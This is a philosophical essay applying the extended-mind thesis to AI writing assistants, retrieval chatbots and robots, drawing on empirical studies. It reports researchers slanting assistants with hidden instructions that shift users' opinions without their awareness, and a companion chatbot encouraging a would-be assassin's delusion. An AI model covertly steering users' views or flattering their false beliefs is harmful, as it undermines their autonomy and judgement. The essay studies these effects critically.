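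Nell Wooden is harder to replace with a store of information. She knew the names, but she also had to recognise faces in a crowded lobby. We would readily call this cognitive if it happened in her husband's head, so the parity principle seems to cover it. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, a paper on shared remembering, mentions the related idea that people often serve as "prosthetic devices" for one another by lending skills that the other person lacks. Another person can therefore contribute a skill as well as a record. But that skill is only part of her, and John Wooden could use it without her opinions of the people she recognised becoming his.

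These examples are weaker precedents for an AI delegate than they first seem. A delegate that keeps its principal's calendar might hold some of the principal's beliefs, and one that recognises faces for its principal might do some of the principal's thinking. But neither would make the whole delegate part of the principal, just as Olaf's wife doesn't become part of Olaf by keeping track of his appointments. That stronger conclusion would need a further argument.

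There is also a reason to think the stronger conclusion is false for many couples. Slors points out that people often extend each other's abilities, whereas the extension between Otto and his notebook goes only one way. Suppose that Olaf's wife relies on him for their bank details just as he relies on her for his appointments. If relying on someone in this way made that whole person part of oneself, Olaf and his wife would each be part of the other. Two different things can't each be part of the other, so they would have to be the same person.

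The problem disappears if what they share is information. Some of her memories also serve as his beliefs and some of his serve as hers, so their minds overlap without either containing the other. Clark allowed for this kind of sharing in his reply to the philosopher Martin Davies, who had suggested that people should have a kind of access to their own beliefs that nobody else has, whereas anybody can read a notebook. Clark gave the case of two personalities in one body who can both recall the same childhood, and he saw no reason why sharing the memories should make them any less a part of each. The argument about mutual reliance doesn't apply if Olaf relies on his wife and she never relies on him, so she might then be part of him.

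## A tampered notebook and a slanted writing assistant: resources shaped by someone else's goals

Suppose someone imitates Otto's handwriting and changes "53rd Street" in his notebook to "51st Street". The notebook is still inert, and Otto trusts it as much as before, but one of its entries now serves another person's purpose.

Kim Sterelny raised this kind of tampering as an objection to the extended mind in *Externalism, Epistemic Artefacts and The Extended Mind* (2004). Inside the body, he argues, signals pass between parts that evolved to cooperate, and natural selection has favoured reliable signals, so they need little checking. Perception calls for more caution. Clark gives the example of a cat that stops and looks hard before crossing a lawn, even when the way seems clear. Otto has to perceive his notebook, so Sterelny thinks it stays outside Otto's mind.

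Parsell (2005) explains in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment* why the objection is especially awkward for Clark and Chalmers. They need the notebook to be reliable and Otto to accept its entries automatically. If other people might tamper with the notebook, Otto can keep it reliable only by checking it, and then he no longer accepts its entries automatically.

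### How guarded is Otto?

Clark agrees that people can deceive us through what we perceive, but he denies that we are always on guard. In experiments on change blindness, people watching a short film often don't notice large changes to the scene while they attend to something else. Clark thinks this happens because the brain relies on the scene itself instead of storing a detailed memory of it. The strategy is sensible because, outside laboratories and magic shows, hardly anyone rearranges a scene while we are looking elsewhere.

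Clark's criterion is that the less a person guards against deception through a channel, the more that channel works like an inner one. Sterelny could answer that what matters is how easily someone could deceive Otto, whether or not Otto worries about it.

Clark replies that every channel is vulnerable to the right attacker. Psychologists can already create false memories, and an alien who could interfere with Otto's synapses could do worse. He cares about the normal level of risk in a person's surroundings, and he takes people's checking habits as a good guide to it.

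Parsell defends the extended mind differently, by arguing that guarding need not take extra attention. If the brain works as a network of simple units rather than by manipulating symbols, wariness may be a by-product of how it handles information. People can also leave some of the guarding to their surroundings (presumably by putting a lock on the notebook, for example). If Parsell is right, Otto could accept an entry without thinking and still have some protection. But then we couldn't judge how well protected he is by how relaxed he seems.

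### When someone profits from the trust

Clark suggests that if Otto doesn't worry about forgers, "maybe that is because the channel is as secure as it needs to be". This is a reasonable guess for a paper notebook, since Otto uses it every day and would probably have noticed if it kept sending him to the wrong places. It is a poor guess when someone profits from a person's trust and also controls what makes a thing seem trustworthy. A confidence trickster, for example, tries to make the victim stop checking. By Clark's criterion, each success brings the trickster's information closer to being part of the victim's mind, and if the victim never suspected the deception, the information would count as fully integrated.

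Clark could accept this for individual beliefs. If a surgeon secretly altered Inga's memory overnight, she would wake up believing that the museum was on 51st Street. The belief would be false and the result of someone else's scheme, but it would still be hers. Equal treatment suggests that the forged entry in Otto's notebook is likewise his belief. We could avoid that conclusion by requiring that Otto endorsed the entry earlier, but we don't require this of Inga.

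Low defences can help to show that a piece of information works as someone's belief, but they can't show that the process selecting the information belongs to that person. If the surgeon came back every night and decided what Inga would remember the next day, the surgeon's decisions wouldn't become Inga's, however little she suspected. The difference is easy to miss with an ordinary notebook, because Otto selects the entries himself.

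### Scaffolding that works against its user

Philosophers who write about the extended mind have mostly discussed tools that help their users. In *4E cognition and the dogma of harmony* (2021), Aagaard criticises the field for presuming that people and their tools cooperate. ("4E cognition" covers the views that thinking is embodied, embedded, enacted or extended.) He offers bad habits and the loss of skills as examples of conflict between people and tools. His concern is the presumption of cooperation, not whether the mind extends beyond the head.

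A bad habit need not benefit anyone, but Timms and Spurrett (2021), in *Hostile Scaffolding*, look at cases in which somebody does gain, such as casinos and gambling machines. By cognitive scaffolding they mean anything outside a person that changes what a task demands of that person's thinking, such as a slide rule, which lets someone multiply by moving one scale along another. Scaffolding is hostile when it undermines the interests of the person attempting the task and serves those of someone else who influenced its design or placement. If you waste so much time on an appealing calendar app that a competitor beats you, the app is hostile scaffolding only if the competitor had something to do with it, for example by recommending it in the hope that this would happen.

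Their main example is a slot machine player deciding whether to keep playing. On an honest mechanical machine, a player who watched the reels for long enough could get a fair idea of the odds. On later machines, a random number generator picks the result and the reels only display it. The generator chooses among many more positions than the reels show, and a disproportionate share of those positions correspond to blanks, so a player who judges the odds by the reels will be too optimistic. This was deliberate, as the inventor wrote in the 1984 patent that the machine should be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it really offers. Manufacturers also worked to preserve the feel of a mechanical handle after it had stopped giving players any control, so that players would trust the machine.

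Casinos also track individual players. Timms and Spurrett describe a 2005 plan by the casino company Harrah's for a system to predict when a player's losses were about to become too painful. Shortly before that point, the casino would send over an employee with vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits directly to the machine.

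Sterelny has argued that manipulation through shared resources is rarely worth the effort. Someone who wanted to misdirect one passenger by altering underground maps would have to alter many of them. Timms and Spurrett agree about the maps, but point out that a casino controls the whole building, can follow each player, and profits from anyone who stays longer. They add that the owner of a social media app can get similar control over its users without a building.

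These examples show that a thing can shape someone's thinking in detail while working against their interests. It is less clear whether it becomes part of their thinking. Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding "deep" when much of the processing happens outside the person, and they treat deep scaffolding as a form of extended cognition. The parity principle partly supports this view, because a faulty sense of probability inside a player's head would still be part of the player's thinking. But the tracking system predicts when the player will leave, which is a problem the casino wants solved, not the player. If the system extends anyone's thinking, it extends that of the casino's managers.

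The field has since addressed harm more directly. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025) wrote the *Introduction* to a collection of papers on how outside structures can damage people's thinking.

### An assistant with an opinion

A writing assistant is a closer test than a slot machine, because its output can end up as the user's own words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 had an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media, and 491 had one whose suggestions criticised it. The assistant, which used OpenAI's language model GPT-3, suggested a continuation whenever a participant paused, and the participant could accept it word by word.

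In early trials, if someone argued strongly against the side the assistant was meant to support, the model's suggestions went along with them. The researchers therefore inserted a hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for a continuation that supported the chosen side. Their goal thus shaped each suggestion, but the assistant was not optimizing for persuasion, because it did not check whether participants had changed their minds or try another approach if they hadn't.

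Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side their assistant favoured. Haste explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write the required five sentences.

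Opinions shifted too. In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount. These effects are small by the usual standards, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, but the task took only about six minutes on average.

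Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's slant called its suggestions unbalanced. Among those whose views it opposed, 30% did, but more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Most participants also thought the assistant hadn't affected their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues used only one topic, chosen partly because few people have entrenched views on it, and they deliberately made the slant strong. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues (*Science Advances*, March 2026), covered several topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.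 Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias and of its influence on them. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, put the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, though this figure is second-hand.

The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions did when participants read them as static text. An earlier version of the abstract attributed this partly to people working the assistant's views into their own writing. The published abstract, which beSpacific reproduces in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, claims only that easier access to the biased information doesn't fully explain the influence. That caution seems right, because Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among participants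 who used none of the suggested text, and they can't have persuaded themselves by adopting the assistant's sentences.

Warning participants about the bias didn't reduce its effect, whether they read the warning before or after writing. Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". The researchers had modelled the warnings on those in real AI applications, according to a passage from the paper that Unsung quotes in *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. This suggests that the warnings people are likely to see in practice don't work, though a more specific one might.

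### Influence without endorsement

Participants were more selective about the assistant's suggestions than Otto is about the entries in his notebook. In the 2023 experiment, they wrote 63% of their sentences without using the assistant's text and took only 11.5% entirely from it. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions. Participants also accepted more when the suggestions probably matched their own views, which suggests that they were judging the text. But in the later experiments, even people who used none of the text shifted their views, which suggests that such judgment gives limited protection.

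This makes "low defences" hard to apply. Someone who turns down a suggestion seems to have defended against it. If their opinion shifts anyway, we could call their defences high, because they were checking, or low, because the checking didn't work. Clark has people's actual practices in mind, so he should probably say that a careful participant's defences were fairly high. The assistant would then be like a persuasive acquaintance, who influences the participant's mind without being part of it. If we measured defences by their success instead, the assistant would come closer to being an inner channel, but only because it had manipulated the participant.

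The failure of the warnings raises the same difficulty. The warnings may have left people no more careful than before, in which case their defences stayed low in Clark's sense, or people may have become more careful but it made no difference. Clark's criterion treats these cases differently, although the effect on people's opinions could be the same.

On either reading, the experiments don't show that the assistant became part of anyone's mind. They measured opinions that participants expressed in a survey afterwards, without the assistant's help, whereas Otto needs his notebook each time. A session of a few minutes also can't meet the condition of constant use. Someone who wrote everything with the same assistant for years might meet that condition, and might come to accept its suggestions with much less thought (other researchers have measured how often people accept a chatbot's answers).

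### Whose opinion the post expresses

The posts arguably express the participants' own opinions, since participants chose to accept each suggestion that ended up in a post, and people often form an opinion on a subject while writing about it. The survey gives this some support, because opinions moved in the same direction as the posts. But the posts moved further, by about 0.5 standard deviations compared with about 0.2 in the survey. Some participants may therefore have posted arguments that went beyond what they believed, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ.

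Others may have come to think that they had held the new opinion all along. Jakesch and colleagues worried that asking for opinions before the task would make people feel committed to their answers, so they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, yet the assistant shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. This effect is small, and faulty recollection is only the most likely explanation. But if it is right, we can't settle whose opinion a post expresses by asking the writer, who may sincerely give the wrong history. A requirement of prior endorsement would also be harder to apply, since people may remember endorsing things that they hadn't.

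We could explain Otto's walk without mentioning his notebook because it gave back what he had put in. In the writing-assistant study, one group wrote more favourable posts about social media than the other. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the participants' earlier opinions can't explain the difference between the groups. To explain it, we have to mention the hidden instruction and the researchers' purpose in giving it.

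The resulting opinions can still belong to the participants, just as people hold opinions they got from newspapers and friends as their own. But the process that selected the arguments was not theirs, for the same reason that the surgeon's choices were not Inga's. If the participants had written the hidden instruction themselves, to help them argue for what they already thought, the assistant would have served their purpose, and the case for counting it as part of their thinking would be much stronger. It would still have given them sentences they had never written down or considered, which Otto's notebook never does.

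## A chatbot that answers from its user's documents

Suppose Otto scans his notebook and connects it to a chatbot. When he wants to know where the museum is, he types the question and reads the reply. The entries are still his, nobody has slanted the chatbot, and it does nothing until he asks. But he reads a new sentence that a language model composed in reply.

Chatbots of this kind usually work by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe one they built, called Digital Andy, to answer questions about Clark's philosophy.

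### How Digital Andy answers a question

They started with 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, and split the text into 7,931 paragraphs for one version of the store and 1,086 longer sections for another. Another model converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers. These numbers work like map coordinates, so passages with similar meanings end up close together.

When someone asks a question, an app converts it into numbers in the same way and finds the nearest passages, 20 when searching paragraphs or five when searching sections. It puts these passages into a prompt with the question and an instruction to use them in the answer. The language model, which is also instructed to impersonate Clark, then writes the reply. The model's internal settings don't change, so it doesn't learn Clark's work the way a student would.

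Smart and colleagues put 20 questions to GPT-3.5 with retrieval on and off. With retrieval off and no instruction to impersonate Clark, the model didn't recognise "wideware", one of Clark's terms, and answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With retrieval on, it answered both questions correctly. The researchers judged the answers informally and took only the first reply to each question, so this is more a demonstration than an experiment.

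### When the answer isn't in the notebook

Retrieval can fail even if the information is in the store. Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when it searched paragraphs but not when it searched sections, because a passing mention of a cat makes little difference to the numbers that represent a long section. Otto's access to an entry could therefore depend on how a programmer had divided the notebook. This alone doesn't disqualify the chatbot, because human memory also depends on having the right cue, and Clark and Chalmers don't require perfect access.

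More importantly, a reply may not come from Otto's entries at all. Smart and colleagues found that the model could explain both "wideware" and Otto with retrieval off, as long as they told it to impersonate Clark. Its training data presumably included his work. The database may therefore add nothing to what the model already contains, which they call the redundancy problem.

They reply that a method can count as part of thinking even when another is available. Someone who can work out 777 × 999 in their head may still use pen and paper, and if writing a sum down is ever part of thinking, it is here too. All that matters is whether the retrieved passages affect the answer, and there are signs that they do. One question was about the dark room problem. If brains work by predicting their inputs, as one theory holds, why don't animals just stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?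 The model connected the problem to that theory only when retrieval was on.

This seems a good defense of the language model, but Otto needs to know whether the chatbot is reporting what he wrote. Twin Otto's mistaken entry, "51st Street", is supposed to be his belief. If he uses a chatbot instead of a notebook, the language model has almost certainly learned the address of such a famous museum in training. It might repeat his mistake, as its instructions suggest, or it might correct it. If it gives the correct address, Twin Otto walks to 53rd Street, and his entry has not guided him. The correction is useful, but it comes from outside his beliefs, as a friend's would.

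Private information mostly avoids this problem. Smart and colleagues point out that redundancy wouldn't arise with unpublished material, and a language model's training data wouldn't include the date of Otto's dentist appointment. The chatbot is therefore most like the notebook when Otto asks about his own affairs and a single entry contains the answer.

Answering many questions takes more than one entry. If Otto asks which of his friends he has neglected this year, the chatbot might compare 200 entries and give him a name. That answer doesn't follow obviously from what Otto already believed, as the belief that kangaroos can't fly does, so he had no opinion before he asked. He may well believe the answer afterwards, but so may anyone who reads something new in a newspaper.

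### Who starts the search

Smart and colleagues were mainly asking whether the *language model* has something like an extended mind, with the database as its notebook. They conclude that Digital Andy doesn't qualify. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas the language model never starts a search. The app receives the question, runs the search, calls the model and displays the reply, so one could just as easily call the model part of the app. (The paper notes that this is the lead author's view, and that the three disagree about how much it matters.)

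The same reasoning favours the person using a chatbot, who starts the process and acts on the result. Smart and colleagues consider a case in which someone called George looks things up for Otto, either when Otto asks or by watching him and anticipating what he will need. They think Otto could still count as believing what is in the store, because describing him this way would help us predict what he does. Otto's chatbot does George's job, so it isn't a problem in itself that Otto no longer does the searching.

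In some newer systems, the language model can start the search itself. One method searches the database only when the probabilities of the words in a draft suggest that the answer is likely to be poor. Other models search the web or call a mathematics program without an explicit instruction. Smart and colleagues think such systems avoid their objection, which makes them better candidates for having extended minds of their own, but not for being part of Otto's. If anything, a system that decides when to consult its own external memory seems less like part of someone else's memory, though their argument doesn't rule out a system that has an extended mind and is also part of another person's.

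### Clark on Google and Clark on generative AI

Clark is optimistic about generative AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), he argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about AI's threats and promises.

Clark doesn't recommend trusting it blindly. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper about repetitive information seeking with AI, he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that ensure the thinking we hand over improves our own thinking instead of degrading it. We should be as careful about what we let AI do for us as about what we let into our biological minds.

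This advice is hard to reconcile with Clark's judgment in "Memento's Revenge" that Google on a phone fails the condition of automatic endorsement, under which retrieved information "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny". If people follow his later advice and examine what a chatbot tells them, the chatbot fails the same condition.

There are good reasons to follow the advice. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite evidence that when language models state their confidence, they mostly give figures between 80% and 100%, whether or not they are right. A sensible person checks a chatbot's answers, which Otto doesn't do with his notebook. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended".

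Clark's two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the verdict on Google was about when information counts as a person's belief, whereas a hybrid thinking system could be a case of extended cognition only. As Gallagher argued about the notebook, stopping to reflect on an entry adds to the thinking. But if the 2025 argument is only about cognition, it can't rely on the example of Otto, which was about belief.

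The verdict on Google also depended on how people treated search results at the time. People who accept a chatbot's answers as readily as their own memories would meet the condition, even if trusting it that much might be unwise.

### How readily people accept a chatbot's answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

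In their first study, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a GPT-4o chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. People with access to the chatbot opened it for slightly more than half the questions.

When participants did open the chatbot, they accepted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with the chatbot available solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and only 31.5% of those it got wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

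Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands a limited task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps control of the reasoning.

The 79.8% figure overstates how much people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and participants working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some people who accepted a wrong answer probably just agreed with it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, though it includes questions for which people never opened the chatbot. If those who opened it would otherwise have done as well as people working alone, their accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points.

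In a second study, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but barely changed this pattern. Those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% without the limit.

Payment and feedback had more effect. In a third study, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted more than half. They also accepted slightly more of the correct answers, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything.

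### Accepting an answer and already believing it

By Clark's standard, many of these participants treated the chatbot much more like memory than he thought people treated Google. The comparison isn't exact, because someone might accept a wrong answer after checking the reasoning carefully and missing the mistake. The studies also involved seven puzzles in one sitting, whereas Otto uses his notebook constantly, and the answers didn't come from the participants' own documents.

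If we take surrender as automatic endorsement, the people who check least come closest to having a chatbot as part of their minds. In the first study, these people trusted AI more and scored lower on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). It seems odd that careless use should help a chatbot qualify, but Clark and Chalmers can reply that they were not describing good thinking, and that gullible people's beliefs are as much their own as anyone else's.

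A bigger difficulty is that Otto is supposed to have had his belief before he looked in his notebook, whereas participants in these studies who asked a chatbot about a puzzle quickly accepted an answer that was new to them. Cognitive surrender shows how easily a chatbot can give someone a new belief, but not that the chatbot was already storing that belief for them.

Shaw and Nave propose that AI is now a third system of human thinking, alongside intuition and deliberation. They call it a "co-agent in reasoning", not merely a tool or an extension. But their experiments can't distinguish between a chatbot that is a third part of participants' thinking and an outside adviser they trust too much, because participants would accept answers at the same rate in either case.

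### Trusting a source without checking every answer

Otto might avoid the conflict between trust and scrutiny by checking the chatbot's general reliability instead of each reply. Suppose he tests it for a month and finds that it always gets his appointments right but sometimes mixes up his friends. He could then accept what it tells him about appointments without checking and look up anything about friends himself. People treat their own memories similarly. Someone may rely on their memory for faces but write down every phone number.

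This meets the automatic endorsement condition for one kind of answer, and it is also good practice. The participants who received payment and feedback in the third study moved a little in this direction by becoming better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But most of us don't find out straight away whether each answer was correct. With our own memories, we also usually have some sense of how sure we are, which helps us decide when to check them. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that a language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for that sense.

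Otto could also check the source. Digital Andy's app can list the passages it retrieved for each answer. If Otto's chatbot does the same, he can open the entry about the dentist and read what he wrote. He is then endorsing the entry, as he always did, and using the chatbot as an index to his notebook. The original argument for the notebook applies to that entry, but it doesn't cover the text the chatbot composed.

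### Parts that do different jobs

We can also avoid the conflict by no longer comparing the chatbot with memory. The philosophers Richard Menary and John Sutton base the extended mind on complementarity instead. On their view, something outside the head can be part of a person's thinking even if it does nothing that a brain does, because inner and outer parts can contribute differently to the same task. Written numbers help with long multiplication because, unlike numbers held in memory, they stay the same while we work on the next step.

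Clark has long held a similar view of human nature. *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* quotes him as writing that humans, more than any other creature, use instruments, media and notations to "complement" their basic capacities.

If we accept complementarity, the chatbot can be part of Otto's thinking even though he scrutinizes its answers instead of automatically believing them. It can search 200 entries faster than he can read ten, and he knows which of his friends moved to Australia and would not expect a visit. When he uses that knowledge to reject a name the chatbot suggests, he is doing his part of the work.

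Complementarity, however, includes too much. A student and a tutor also contribute different things to solving a problem. The comparison with Inga's memory at least gave us a reason to count the notebook as part of Otto's mind and not just as something that helps him. Without that comparison, complementarity needs another way to distinguish part of a mind from something that helps it. Menary looks at how closely people integrate the outside resource into what they do, often through learned practices. That seems right for written arithmetic, but people who work together are often closely integrated too, so it doesn't distinguish the chatbot from the tutor.

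People and AI don't always complement each other well either. Margondai and colleagues report that, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others (2024), combining a person with an AI system often gave worse results than using the better of the two alone. The results varied enormously, and most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's chatbots. Still, they show that adding a capable system to a person is not enough to produce a well-matched pair. Poor results wouldn't show that the AI was outside the person's thinking, since a person's own memory is part of their thinking even when it works badly.

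### Extenders and autonomous systems

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed a category for AI of this kind in their 2019 paper *AI Extenders*. Much AI works only as a tool that someone thinks with, and they call such tools AI extenders. They contrast these with the usual picture of an AI system as autonomous and separate from humans, with goals that we need to align with ours. An extender falls somewhere between a fully external system, only loosely connected to its user, and a process that the user has learned to carry out entirely in the brain.

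Margondai and colleagues prefer this category to the original conditions because it doesn't require automatic endorsement. It also allows for the ways AI differs from a notebook. An extender can adapt to its user and has abilities of its own, so it brings risks of manipulation, dependency and loss of skill.

The evidence on loss of skill is mixed. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced doctors who routinely used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before this routine use to 22.4% afterwards, but the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect the rate. By contrast, two reviews of classroom research found that calculators improved students' skills.

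On Clark and Chalmers's account, our dependence on a tool makes it a better candidate for being part of our thinking, even if the tool has made us worse at thinking without it. If a doctor has lost the ability to spot growths unaided, she would do worse as soon as she lost the AI, just as a Tetris player would do worse without the rotation key. Her dependence also makes the arrangement risky. New Scientist reports Clark's similar concern that people who rely on generative AI will be vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack makes it unavailable.

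The company that runs the chatbot can also change or withdraw it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that disrupting a system someone reasons with needs a justification proportionate to what they lose. It bases this on cognitive liberty, a person's right to control their own thinking, and says this applies even if the system only supports their thinking and isn't part of it. If so, Otto could have a complaint against the company without proving that the chatbot was part of his mind.

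A document chatbot is an extender because it works only when Otto asks it something. But whether a system is an extender depends on how someone uses it as well as on how it works. The same language model would be an extender when it answers Otto's questions, but not when it books his travel on its own.

### Between intending and extending

Users sometimes adopt a chatbot's answer as something to say, rather than only taking information from it. Suppose Otto asks the chatbot to help him write a birthday letter to Inga. It finds an old entry about a walk by the river and suggests a sentence about how often he thinks of that day. Otto likes the sentence and keeps it. He didn't intend to write it before he saw it, but it isn't entirely somebody else's, because he chose it and it draws on his own notes.

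Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, offer the word "midtended" for this. They place it between intended creation, which a person steers from within, and extended processes, which bring in things from outside the body. They think generative AI differs from older tools because it can repeatedly produce structured output as the work proceeds. Otto's pen, for example, affects what he writes but doesn't suggest sentences.

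This describes the letter well, and better than "extended" does, but it doesn't settle whether the sentence expresses what Otto thinks. The co-writing experiments suggest that Otto may not know either, since most participants whose opinions shifted were unaware that the assistant had influenced them.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent, because it doesn't produce or sustain itself by its own activity and doesn't generate its own goals. They compare it to a library that talks. On this view, the chatbot is not a second agent even if it helps form Otto's intentions, and Otto's letter has only one author in the full sense, however much the chatbot contributed to it.

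Chalmers is more willing to describe language models in terms of agency. According to the abstract of the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that they can be understood as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks we are talking to something that lasts as long as a conversation and its memory, not to the underlying model.

He also gave a talk called "Do large language models extend the mind?" at a 2023 workshop at UC Riverside, and returned to the subject in a keynote the following year. Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers* quotes him as saying that as social AI systems become more agent-like, "they will decreasingly extend the mind". This is a striking concession from one of the inventors of the extended-mind thesis, but the report doesn't give his argument for it.

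If Chalmers is right, extension is a matter of degree, and Otto's document chatbot is still a fairly good candidate for being part of his mind. It has little opportunity to pursue goals of its own, since it answers one question and then waits for the next. Formal tests can partly settle whether a system really is an agent. But Chalmers was speaking of social AI, and even a chatbot that only answers questions can seem like a companion.

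### Tool and companion

People often say that a chatbot hallucinates when it produces something false. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people can also hallucinate *with* a chatbot, because they use it to think, remember and tell the story of their own lives. The chatbot might introduce a mistake into this shared process, or it might agree with a false belief the person already has and add to it.

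One of her examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied with encouragement. Osler thinks chatbots are unusually seductive because they are tools for thinking, like a notebook, but also seem like another person who shares one's view of the world.

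The same chatbot can have both functions at different times, or in different parts of one conversation, although Clark's account makes them look hard to combine. Otto's notebook is supposed to be "transparent", meaning that he uses it without paying attention to it, and we usually do pay attention to a companion. But Otto might check the time of an appointment without thinking about the chatbot, and then tell it about his day. Olaf's wife already has both functions for him.

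Otto can be misled if he mistakes a record of his own beliefs for a companion's opinion. Suppose he has written several times that his neighbour is stealing his post, and asks the chatbot whether it is true. The search finds the passages closest to the question, which are his own earlier suspicions, and the language model turns them into a clear and sympathetic account of the thefts. This account may accurately record what Otto believes, but if he takes it as a companion's opinion, it will seem to confirm his suspicion. When Olaf's wife agrees with him about a neighbour, her agreement is some evidence that he is right because she can see and remember things for herself, whereas the chatbot's only information about Otto's neighbour is what Otto wrote.

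## A robot that acts on Otto's stored intentions

Otto has to read his notebook or his chatbot's output and then act on it himself. A machine could do the acting too. In *The Narrow Mind*, an undated draft, the philosopher Brie Gertler imagines Otto programming a mobile robot with the information from his notebook. The robot goes with him to the museum and reminds him where he is going when he forgets. If the notebook held some of Otto's beliefs, the robot now holds them.

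Gertler uses the robot to argue against the extended mind, but she accepts more of Clark and Chalmers's argument than most critics do. She agrees that the notebook's entries play the same role as the standing beliefs in Otto's brain, and concludes that neither the entries nor those beliefs are part of his mind.

### How a stored belief could move something

Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook entry directly affects what Otto does, since Twin Otto, who wrote "51st Street", walks somewhere else. Gertler replies that the entry works only through the occurrent belief each man forms when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street. She argues that although the entry is one of the causes of a man's walk, it adds nothing to our explanation of where he goes once we know what he consciously believes as he sets off.

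This argument is too quick, because a later cause in a chain always makes the earlier ones redundant in this sense. If we hold fixed the nerve signals reaching Otto's legs, his conscious belief makes no difference to where he walks either, but Gertler doesn't think conscious beliefs explain nothing.

The robot is for anyone who says that stored beliefs can also cause behaviour without a conscious thought in between. Her argument goes roughly like this:

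1. The information in the robot includes some of Otto's standing beliefs.
2. Standing beliefs can cause movements directly.
3. A movement that a person's mental states cause directly is that person's behaviour.
4. So when the stored information moves the robot, the movement is Otto's behaviour.

In Gertler's example, Otto walks beside the robot, so it is easy to give him some credit for what it does. The conclusion is harder to accept if the robot goes out alone. Suppose that on Monday Otto decides to see the exhibition on Thursday, and programs the robot to collect a ticket on Wednesday. By Wednesday he has forgotten the plan, and he is asleep on the sofa when the robot walks to 53rd Street and comes back with the ticket. The robot follows fixed steps, so if the museum had been shut, it would have come home without a ticket. If the argument is right, Otto himself walked to 53rd Street, even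 though he was asleep at home.

### Counting the errand as Otto's

Someone could accept this, and the view has some merit. We would say that Otto bought a ticket on Wednesday, even though he was asleep at the time. Similarly, once you set up a standing order with your bank for your rent, you pay it each month whether or not you think about it.

Otto did buy the ticket, but this doesn't support the idea that the plan in the robot is one of his mental states, because people can buy things through others. You can pay your rent through a bank without the bank's computer being part of your mind, and Otto could have bought his ticket by sending a friend. Walking can't be delegated in this way, since Otto hasn't walked anywhere if his friend goes instead.

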